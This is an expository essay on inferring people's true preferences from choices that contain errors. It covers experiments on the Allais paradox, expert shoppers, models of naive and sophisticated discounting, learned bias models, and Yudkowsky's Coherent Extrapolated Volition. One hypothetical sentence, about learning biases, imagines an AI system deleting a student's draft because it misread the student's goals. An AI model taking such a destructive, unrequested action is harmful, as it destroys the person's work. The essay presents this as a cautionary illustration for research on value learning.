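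Researchers have since repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments. Sixty initially broke the principle, and 32 of them switched to obeying it after reading the argument in its favour. Of the 87 who initially obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for that pattern, and two switched to its reverse, taking the risk in the first choice and playing safe in the second. The share of participants who broke the principle was about 41 per cent both before and after the arguments. If every revision corrects an error, 32 people were initially wrong to break the principle and 33 were initially wrong to obey it.

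Some of these revisions look more like corrections than others. Half of the 32 people who switched to obeying the principle had started with the reverse of Allais's pattern. Nobody seems to have proposed a rationale for that reverse pattern, so these people had probably noticed a slip. Allais's pattern does have a rationale, the special value of certainty, so people who gave it up were switching from one defensible pattern to another, and it is less clear that they were correcting a mistake.

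### Letting people choose their own rules

Only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people regard such choices as mistakes, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026). Some present arguments about particular gambles, as Slovic and Tversky did. Others ask people to endorse general rules and then show them where their choices broke those rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced this second method in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). In it, the participant supplies the standard instead of an authority.

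Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Participants saw six axioms, explained with coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles. For each axiom, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. For example, someone who preferred A to B and B to C could let the transitivity axiom choose A over C.
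2. They made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier participants often broke the axioms on them.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

Any decision could determine a participant's payment. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom to detect people who would agree to any rule. For example, the opposite of transitivity says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A.

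About 85 per cent of participants endorsed a given axiom, and about 10 per cent endorsed its opposite. But people who endorsed an axiom were no more likely to obey it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't endorse it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people that tested only the independence axiom and its opposite. The table shows how participants in both experiments responded when their choices conflicted with rules they had endorsed.

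| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

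The laboratory results for all six axioms are good evidence that people often regard breaking an axiom as a mistake. Participants were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom. When shown the opposite rules, they more often dropped the rule, so they weren't simply obeying whatever rule appeared on the screen.

The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom at issue between Allais and Savage. In the laboratory, participants left almost half of these conflicts unresolved. Online, participants endorsed independence far more often than its opposite, a rule designed to be unattractive, by 75 per cent to 25. But when they could revise their answers, they treated the two almost identically. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants pay less attention, which makes their answers noisier.

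The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. When their choices conflicted with independence, 36 per cent of those with below-average scores changed their choices and 17 per cent dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27 per cent changed their choices and 30 per cent dropped the axiom. This is only a correlation, but if careful thinking led people to accept independence, we would expect higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the axiom less often.

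Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised choices better reflect what a person wants, because the person now has strictly more information. Researchers can test parts of this assumption by using the opposite rules to help measure obedience and comparing early conflicts with late ones to help measure fatigue. In a version that charged participants a dollar to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. At least some of the unresolved conflicts therefore probably reflect tiredness rather than a considered wish to be inconsistent. Researchers could also ask participants again a month later, or show them the original display again, to see whether the revised choices last.

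If a person's changed preference lasts, and the person also resists the argument for the other side, this shows that the new preference is stable. But an effective advertisement can also permanently change what someone wants. Calling the change a correction requires assuming that the later chooser has authority over the earlier one. This assumption is most convincing when the person endorsed the rule before knowing what it would imply, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, because the person is then judged by their own standard.

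Even then, the rule doesn't determine what the person values. Someone who breaks independence in Allais's problem can comply by taking both safer gambles or both riskier ones. Savage took the safer ones because, he said, his personal taste favoured the sure $500,000. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to show whether revision makes people more cautious or less.

### What pharmacists buy for a headache

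In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold a packet of 100 Bayer aspirin tablets on its website for $6.29, and its own brand, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. If Dana buys the Bayer, she may be wrong about what she gets for the extra $4.30, or she may value something about the brand, such as its familiarity. Asking her to reflect might not help if she doesn't know much about aspirin.

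Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, looked at what experts buy. In their model, a shopper buys the national brand whenever its perceived extra benefit is at least as great as its extra price. If Bayer costs $4.30 more than the store brand and Dana thinks it is worth $5 more to her, she buys it. If it is really worth only $1 more, she loses $3.30. Her purchase reveals only the perceived benefit. To estimate the real benefit, Bronnenberg and colleagues assumed that experts perceive it correctly and that it is the same for experts and everyone else.

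Bronnenberg and colleagues combined records of 77 million shopping trips by 125,114 American households between 2004 and 2011 with surveys that asked the same households about their occupations and the active ingredients of five brands of headache remedy. The average shopper chose a national brand for 26 per cent of headache remedies, and pharmacists for 9 per cent. After adjustment for income, other demographic differences, and where and when people shopped, pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand. Shoppers who could name all five ingredients were 19 points more likely to choose the store brand than those who could name none.

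Judged by this method, ordinary shoppers aren't always mistaken. When buying salt, sugar and baking soda, chefs chose the store brand about 12 percentage points more often than similar shoppers did. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were on average only 2 per cent less likely to buy a national brand. If chefs are good stand-ins, most people who pay extra for branded food are getting something they want.

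The conclusion depends on the premise that experts differ from other people in what they know and not in what they like. The 15-point gap could come from knowledge, taste, or both, and these can't be separated using the purchases alone. The problem resembles choosing between planner–reward pairs, with knowledge in place of the planner and taste in place of the reward function.

Bronnenberg and colleagues used several comparisons to narrow down the explanation:

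- **General dislike of brands.** Health workers weren't more likely than others to buy store-brand salt or sugar, so they don't seem to avoid brands in general. But chefs did buy more store-brand headache remedies, which could reflect either wider knowledge or a general taste for cheaper brands.
- **Free samples and discounts at work.** Expertise still made a sizable difference among people who were not currently employed.
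- **Other effects of occupation.** Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed store brands were just as safe, having a health occupation made little further difference.
- **Different tastes in medicine.** Given similar incomes and backgrounds, well-informed shoppers had much the same preferences as others for features that the data recorded. This makes it more plausible that they also agree about unrecorded features.

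Together, these comparisons make knowledge the most likely explanation for much of the gap, but they can't rule out differences in how much comfort people get from a familiar name. A more direct test would be to give ordinary shoppers the information and see what they buy. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which Cox, Coney and Ruppe told shoppers that the active ingredients were similar and found no discernible effect on what they bought. Perhaps the shoppers didn't believe it, or perhaps a pharmacist's expertise includes much more than that one fact. The result could also mean that some people know the tablets are alike and still prefer Bayer.

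Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that if people's faith in branded aspirin makes it work better, informing them could make them worse off. Dana might get real relief from Bayer that a pharmacist wouldn't. The pharmacist's choice would then suit the pharmacist but not her, although neither of them had made a mistake. This is an example of Railton's worry that an instrument can disturb what it measures, but here medical researchers could measure the disturbance.

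An average also doesn't show what any one person values. Pharmacists still chose national brands for 9 per cent of their purchases, and if some of them had good reasons, Dana might share those reasons. Economists can use this design to make a reasonable estimate of how many shoppers are making a mistake, but to say whether Dana is one of them, they would need to know which pharmacist she most resembles.

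### Dietitians and sugary drinks

Differences in taste are harder to rule out when the products differ in more than their labels. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, applied a similar method to sugary drinks. They combined American households' purchase records with a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control, and estimated that households would buy about 31 per cent fewer sugary drinks on average if their shoppers knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and had perfect self-control. Partly on this basis, they calculated that the best national tax would be between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce.

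Dietitians provide a benchmark for better knowledge, but no profession provides one for better self-control, so Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky asked people whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Each person sets their own standard, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, but treating a "yes" as a sign of poor self-control is an assumption. Someone who is content with how much they drink might still say yes because they know that dentists disapprove.

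Dietitians may also have chosen their profession because they already cared about health or never liked sweet drinks. To allow for this, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky asked people how much they would enjoy various drinks if health didn't matter, and how important staying healthy was to them. They then compared people who gave similar answers. This makes the shared-taste premise more credible than purchase records alone would.

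However, the right adjustment depends on why dietitians care more about health. If they cared before they trained, the comparison should exclude that difference. If they care because of what they learned, excluding it removes part of the effect of knowledge. Researchers could find out by teaching nutrition to a randomly chosen group and comparing their later purchases with everyone else's. If the course made people care more about their health and buy fewer sugary drinks, we would know that learning caused the change, but we would still have to decide whether the course had corrected their values or replaced them.

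## Modelling a person's errors and then removing them

Dietitians may differ from Dana in taste as well as knowledge, so their purchases are an uncertain guide to what she values. A researcher can instead build an idealized chooser from Dana's own choices. The researcher writes a mathematical model of someone with certain goals who makes certain kinds of mistake, fits it to Dana's behaviour, then removes the mistakes from the model and calculates the resulting choices.

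### A walk past the donut store

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model of this kind for people who have false beliefs and change their minds as rewards get closer. Its example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A method that treats each cigarette as a sign of what the smoker wants may predict the next cigarette very well and still get the smoker's values wrong.

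The model represents a person's beliefs as probabilities, which the person updates by Bayes' rule after seeing something new. These beliefs can start out wrong, so someone who is nearly certain that a noodle shop is open may walk there and find it closed.

For changes of mind, the model uses *hyperbolic discounting*. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but some of them take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. The model reproduces this by multiplying the value of a reward that is $d$ steps away by

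$$\frac{1}{1+kd},$$

where $k$ sets how strongly delay reduces value.

In one example, Alice walks through a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Suppose a meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 100 to her, a donut is worth 50, and $k = 1$. The cafe is 14 steps away and the nearest donut store is 9. The shortest route to the cafe passes a second donut store.

| Where Alice is | Value of the closest donut | Value of the cafe |
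|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 ÷ (1 + 9) = 5 | 100 ÷ (1 + 14) ≈ 6.7 |
| After nine steps, beside the second donut store | 50 ÷ (1 + 1) = 25 | 100 ÷ (1 + 5) ≈ 16.7 |

Alice sets out for the cafe but ends up with a donut, although she could have had one sooner. Evans and colleagues call her Naive because she doesn't foresee that her ranking of the two will change. Beth has the same tastes and discounts in the same way, but she is Sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own future choices correctly. She takes a 16-step route to the cafe that avoids both donut stores. At the start, this is worth about 5.9 to her, still more than the nearest donut.

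An observer has to infer what the walker is like from the walk. Evans and colleagues considered many possible agents, which differed in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness, and used Bayes' rule to work out which best explained each walk. Alice's route suggests she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive with $k = 1$ and values a donut at 50, the cafe must be worth more than 75 to her, or she wouldn't have set out for it. It must also be worth less than 150, or she would have walked past the second store.

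If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken the detour to avoid donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. An AI system designed to help her would offer a route that avoids the donuts in the first case and the noodle shop's opening hours in the second.

In another example, the same person goes to the donut store twice and to the cafe once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the cafe, because the one visit there followed a detour like Beth's. Counting visits would instead suggest a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent also chose the cafe. With so few people, the true split could easily be even, but the result does suggest that many of them did something other than count visits.

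Two other experiments asked people to explain the walks. In one, 120 participants had seen the walker choose the cafe on earlier days, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both Alice's route and Beth's. In the other, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation, and the model's three highest-ranked explanations were the same as theirs.

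These comparisons test the model against human judgement, since nobody knows what Alice "really" values. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for other standards. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people share normative assumptions, a model whose inferences match people's judgements may have captured those assumptions, but the match doesn't show that the assumptions are correct.

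### Switching the errors off

In this model, a person is a list of settings: tastes, beliefs, a type of discounting, a value of $k$ and a number $\alpha$ for how reliably they choose the better option. The probability of an action $a$ is proportional to

$$e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}(a)},$$

where $\mathrm{EU}(a)$ is the total value the person expects from it. At $\alpha = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option.

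To turn Alice into an idealized chooser, we keep her tastes, replace her false beliefs with true ones, set $k$ to zero and make $\alpha$ infinite. The cafe is then worth 100 to her and a donut 50, however far away they are, so she walks to the cafe and stays there. In the earlier notation, fitting the model produces a planner–reward pair $(p, R)$, and the idealization map returns $r(R)$. We needed the same map to remove the lapses of Railton's adviser, but nobody could apply it without already knowing the reward function. Evans and colleagues can apply it because they restrict the possible planners to a short list.

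The idealization and the assumption about the planner are therefore the same here. Once we decide which of the model's settings describe errors, we have also decided what the ideal conditions are. This makes the method unusually transparent, because anyone who disagrees with the idealization can point to the setting they would treat differently.

The planner–reward symmetry is also visible in the equation. An Alice with the opposite tastes and a negative $\alpha$ would take the same walk, and the model excludes her only because it doesn't allow $\alpha$ to be negative.

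Given the list of planners, Alice's behaviour can show that $k$ is probably closer to 1 than to 0, but not that discounting is an error. She might say at the counter that she would simply rather have a donut now than a better lunch later, and the model would fit her behaviour just as well if that were true.

If we agree that her change of mind is a mistake, we can remove it by setting $k$ to zero, but we could also let her discount at a constant rate, so that every extra step reduces a reward by the same proportion. Someone who discounts like this never changes her mind on the way, but consistency alone doesn't determine where she should have lunch, because that also depends on the rate. If each step reduces the value by a fifth, the cafe's five extra steps reduce it from 100 to about 33, compared with 50 for a donut, and Alice goes straight to the nearest donut store. If each step reduces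 the value by a twentieth, the cafe is still worth about 77 and she goes there.

Randomness raises the same problem. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive essentially the same formula by assuming that people always choose their best option but have reasons the observer can't see. Suppose again that Dana takes cake four times in five when she is hungry. If her choices of fruit are slips, a system should order cake for her every time. If she chooses fruit on days when she has a good reason to want it, ordering cake every time would be wrong one day in five.

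When the list of planners is right, a person's errors can be useful evidence. *Human irrationality* describes someone who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about their value. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger. But an observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would conclude that the reward was worth the danger.

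### Correcting a patient's answers

Economists have used this approach for medical and other high-stakes decisions. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, wanted to improve how analysts measure utility before advising someone which option to take. In one standard method, the person states a probability. For example, a doctor might ask a chronically ill patient to imagine a treatment that either cures or kills her, and to say what chance of a cure would make the treatment exactly as good as staying ill. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, expected utility theory implies that her answer is the utility of living with the illness. In another method, the analyst fixes the gamble and asks which certain outcome is equally good.

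According to expected utility theory, the two methods should give the same utilities, but in practice the results differ systematically. One explanation is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, give losses extra weight, and distort probabilities.

Suppose the patient answers 90 per cent. Taken at face value, this puts the utility of her illness at 0.9. But suppose that she treats her present condition as the starting point and that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much for her as an equal gain. Leaving out the distortion of probabilities, her answer means that

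$$0.9\,(1-u) = 2.25 \times 0.1 \times u,$$

so $u = 0.8$. The left side is the appeal of a possible cure, and the right side is the weighted threat of death.

The doctor then learns of a treatment with an 85 per cent chance of a cure. On the uncorrected figure of 0.9 she should decline it, as her own answer implies she would, but on the corrected figure of 0.8 she should accept. The method keeps the utility inferred from her answers using prospect theory, but weighs losses as expected utility theory does, just as the idealized Alice has the same tastes without her discounting.

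Bleichrodt and colleagues use the general estimates that prospect theory provides instead of measuring each person's biases, and they describe this as speculation about the size of the biases. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. This is good evidence that prospect theory describes how people answer such questions, but weaker evidence about one patient. She may give losses no extra weight, in which case her utility really was 0.9 and the correction introduces an error.

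The result also doesn't show that giving losses extra weight is a mistake. The patient may have thought carefully about dying and decided that the risk matters more to her than the cure. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose using the corrected figures only when the analyst can't work through the biases with the person. Talking first seems sensible, since it gives the patient a chance to reject the correction.

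### Why more data doesn't provide an error model

These methods work only if somebody chooses the list of errors well. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that unlimited data would not make that choice easier. He imagines having endless computing power and knowing a person's complete policy, then trying to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought even this "easy" version of the problem was wide open, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems later showed that it has no solution without further assumptions.

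Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces their mistakes. Such a model of Dana would reproduce her habit of drinking coffee at four and lying awake at night. To do better on her behalf, an AI system has to leave out some of her behaviour, and only a model of her mistakes can identify which parts. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but accuracy doesn't distinguish the good parts of Dana's decisions from the bad ones.

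Christiano adds that a person isn't a rational agent with some noise added. Describing every way in which people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals may be as hard as describing human behaviour completely. Cognitive science might help, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question of what the human brain is optimizing was badly defined. If that question has a principled answer, he suspects it is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone was looking for. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related objection to theories that explain biases as good uses of limited thinking power in the environments where people evolved. Such theories could supply a principled planner, but only by assuming that people's goals roughly amount to reproductive success.

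Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains. People driving from one place to another behave fairly rationally, and there is little disagreement about what they are trying to do. He doubts that the same methods could guide an AI system in designing a city or running a company, where actions have many kinds of consequences and it is much less clear which choices are mistakes.

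### Learning the errors from examples

If researchers can't write the list of errors by hand, they could try to have a computer learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show the appeal of this with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But a system that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student could write it again.

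Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. It took a map and a reward function as inputs and predicted what a person would do. They could then run the calculation backwards to find the reward function that best explained a person's actions. Because of the impossibility result, they needed extra assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This doesn't exclude the reversed planner, which is just as constant, so they also tried each of two further assumptions:

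- **Known rewards.** The researchers already know what the person wants in some tasks, and the network learns the planner from those.
- **Near-rationality.** The person is close to optimal. The network therefore starts by imitating a perfectly rational planner and then adjusts to the person's behaviour.

They tested these methods on twelve kinds of simulated walker, including Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, on random grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. They scored each method by the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the most it could have earned. This is the same idealization as before, but with a learned planner instead of a handwritten one.

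| Assumption about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Rational apart from random noise | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 3% |

The versions in the last two rows used the same data and differed only in where the network started. The version without a rational starting point inferred almost useless rewards, but it was better at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of a rational walker's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a rational planner. This is a clear example of Christiano's point that a more accurate model can be a worse guide to what someone wants.

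Learning the planner also introduced errors, because neural networks only approximate good planning. For the rational walker, the learned planners scored about 87 per cent, while an exact planner scored 98. The exact planner also did better for the short-sighted walker, even though it did not match how that walker planned. But it scored only around 9 per cent for some of the noisy walkers. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need some mixture of learning and built-in knowledge of human biases, at least until learned planners improved.

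Better networks would reduce the approximation error but would still need the assumptions. Shah and colleagues could calculate a score because they had given each walker its rewards. With Dana, assuming "near-rationality" would favour the account that gives her the fewest errors, so it would favour the changer, who makes none, over the fruit lover. Shah and colleagues also recognize that real people may have different biases in different tasks, so what a network learned from Dana's driving might not apply to her choice of lunch.

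### Looking inside a poker player

All these methods work from behaviour. Even a complete policy leaves out how a person reaches each decision, and knowing how might show which parts are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this with a poker example. A woman holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Her full house beats anything her opponent Bob could have, unless he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can call or fold, and she calls.

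She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

Now suppose we can read the program she runs. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Armstrong and Mindermann say the first program clearly belongs to someone who wants money and the second to someone who wants Bob.

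This is real progress, because we have learned something her call didn't reveal. But it depends on knowing that a particular quantity in the program represents her chance of winning. The program's labels could be misleading, and a brain has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as the old problem of symbol grounding, which is how a symbol inside a system comes to mean something outside it.

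Even with reliable labels, the last line of the program needs interpreting. "Call if the chance of winning is below one half" could express a wish to lose, or it could be a mistake by someone who wants to win and has the rule backwards. Most people would find the mistake far-fetched, and they would usually be right, but they would be assuming that people's decision rules generally serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching her in other games, such as one where she could see Bob's cards, would help in practice, but only with similar assumptions.

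Evidence from a person's brain seems most useful for identifying false beliefs. If we knew that Beth expected the noodle shop to be open, we would understand much better why she took the long way round. It is harder to imagine a measurement that would show whether Alice's sudden enthusiasm for donuts was a lapse or a change in what she wanted.

### Learners and imperfect experts

Researchers have continued to weaken the assumption that people act as well as they can. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study groups of people with different levels of skill, such as the raters who help train language models. They assume only that everyone has the same goal and that someone can put an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. They don't model how each person makes mistakes.

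Suppose one driver always takes route A and is at most 0.1 worse than the best, and another always takes route B and is at most 0.3 worse. This rules out any reward function that scores route C more than 0.1 above A or more than 0.3 above B. Each new driver can rule out more. Kim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently varied group can identify the reward functions that fit the best behaviour, even if nobody in the group comes close to it. However, a reward function that scores everything equally is never ruled out this way, so they need further rules to exclude it.

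Most of the normative assumptions are in the limits themselves. A tight limit excludes the reversed planner, who pursues the opposite of their goals and so falls far short of them. But we need some idea of what a driver is trying to achieve before we can say that she is within 0.1 of the best.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. Under its weaker assumption, that choices become nearly as good as possible over time, the choices reveal only a best option. Someone who always picks thrillers may love them and dislike everything else, or may like all films equally, and either way those choices are perfect. Under its stronger assumption, that choices come to follow Boltzmann rationality, the occasional romance or documentary is informative too. But the paper acknowledges that this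 isn't a realistic picture of limited human reasoning, because following the rule exactly would require knowing the value of every option exactly.

Under either assumption, later choices count for more than earlier ones. This is reasonable for choices of film, but less so for someone who tries several pastimes and settles on gambling, because a growing addiction can produce the same pattern of choices as learning what one likes.

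*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) keeps the assumption of a rational planner and examines what remains uncertain. It assumes that an observer can see how well each outcome scores by an AI system's own standard, but doesn't know the system's beliefs about what causes what. In the paper's example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well each of two treatments works for its usual patients, and doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of causal beliefs fit everything the AI has done so far, but one favours the first treatment for the new patients and the other favours the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might consider the second treatment anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better.

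The same difficulty would affect an idealized version of Dana. People have usually never been in the ideal conditions, so an observer has to predict Dana's choices there from her choices elsewhere. Even if we knew her tastes and she planned perfectly, we would need to know what else she believes about coffee and sleep to predict what she would drink after learning a new fact about caffeine.

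## Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI system could find out what Dana would drink if she knew more about caffeine by simulating telling her and recording what she does next. It wouldn't have to sort her behaviour into tastes and mistakes first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something like this for all of humanity. He wanted to know what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should aim at, and he didn't want its programmers' moral opinions to settle this forever.

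Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's decision, and uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The two differ only because Fred lacks one simple fact, but other questions require far more knowledge. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, he would need years of education before he could say how an AI should work, and his answer might depend on how those years went.

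Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want if we all "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. The AI should act where the resulting wishes agree. Extrapolation is an idealization map that takes a full description of a person's mind and returns an improved version of that person. Yudkowsky warns that a procedure can be called "extrapolation" without extrapolating anything. For example, a program could replace a person with a potted plant in its model and treat the waving of the leaves as that person's wishes.

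### What each clause adds

The *knew more* clause adds information, such as which box holds the diamond. The LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that new information changes people's goals and gives them new ones, as well as changing their beliefs about how to get what they want. One of its examples is curiosity, which fades if people no longer need to work out for themselves what they want.

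The clause *thought faster* adds computing power. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. He also lets the clause cover thinking smarter, as long as the change is a straightforward extension of how the person already thinks. Giving someone more time requires no standard of good reasoning, because we can let the simulation run. But more time helps only if the person's thinking tends to improve with it, and someone who spends the week defending the first plan may keep that plan and find better excuses for it.

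The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* adds the person's own standards to the idealization. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he really hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI weakens the hatred in its model of Fred, this modeled Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

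Fred's horror alone doesn't justify weakening his hatred, because if the AI had weakened his moral belief instead, the resulting Fred might have regretted sparing Steve. The reason to weaken the hatred is that Fred hopes to lose it. This is a fact about Fred, so the AI needs no moral opinion of its own about hatred. But this reasoning rests on the normative assumption that people's wishes about their own character have authority over their other wishes. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later restatement, includes some increase in self-control and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

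The phrase *had grown up farther together* adds other people. The simulation has to include conversation and argument, because Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to predict what someone would become alone in a padded cell. He also suggests the simulation might leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television. Deciding which to leave out requires a standard for what counts as a good influence.

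The last two clauses say that the AI should extrapolate and interpret our wishes as we would want it to. The AI would check whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what he would choose, and the procedure could rewrite itself if the extrapolated people preferred a different one. People would thus have a say in their ideal conditions, whereas Brandt, Railton and the economists specified those conditions for them.

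They can't choose all of those conditions, however. When a reader asked about giving more weight to wiser people, Yudkowsky replied that nobody can define "flongy" by asking what definition they would choose if they were flongier. But we can ask how Dana would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, improve her by that definition, and ask again. Let $U(s)$ be the result of improving a person $s$ by standards that $s$ accepts. The process then runs

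$$s_0,\quad U(s_0),\quad U(U(s_0)),\quad \dots$$

and stops if it reaches a person for whom $U(s) = s$. Programmers still have to write the first version of $U$. Yudkowsky grants that different reasonable first versions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He would accept this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

### Simulating a person instead of correcting one

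Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as a set of upgrades to a mind, such as new knowledge, a year of thinking, or fifty more years of growing up. The AI would estimate the results from a detailed model of the person.

The simplest upgrades don't require anyone to separate values from errors beforehand. Suppose the AI shows the simulated Fred the inside of both boxes, and he takes box B. Fred's complete policy covers this situation, so every planner–reward pair compatible with the policy predicts his choice. This includes the reversed pair, in which Fred hates diamonds and acts against his own goals. The AI can therefore find out what an informed Fred would choose without knowing which pair is right. By contrast, Evans and colleagues had to list the possible kinds of error before they could infer anything.

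We make a normative assumption when we treat Fred's informed choice as what he wanted. On the reversed account, he is making his usual mistake with better information. Ruling out that account commits us to much less than a complete theory of Fred's errors would, and few people would object to it.

In the mailing-list message *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explained that the AI should work out what extrapolated humanity would *decide*, which is a more general question than what humanity would want. He wrote that people don't maximize utility, and that the original mathematics of utility deduces what someone wants from consistent decisions. In the earlier notation, the AI would act on $I(\pi)$ directly, without solving $r(R) = I(\pi)$ for a reward function. The extrapolated person therefore doesn't have to be a perfectly rational planner. The drawback is that the AI would also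 act on any mistakes that survive the extrapolation.

Other upgrades require the AI to know more about the mind it is changing. To weaken Fred's hatred, it must be able to identify the hatred in his brain. It also has to choose how the person will develop. Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old infant. If the AI adds knowledge and speed to the infant's present mind, the result might be a super-infant with no wish to become an adult human, since adulthood is something its parents want and its genes lead to, not something the infant itself wants. If the AI simulates an ordinary childhood, the result is an ordinary adult. Both simulations could be perfectly accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer simulating a childhood.

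### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can make an extrapolation a poor guide:

- *Spread* is uncertainty about the result. For example, the AI may be able to say only that someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone might not want a banana if they got one, but complain indignantly if they didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

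If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also thinks that distance should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but would not justify encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. He revised the document within days of writing it, and decided that the first version of the AI might not need such rules for weighing wishes.

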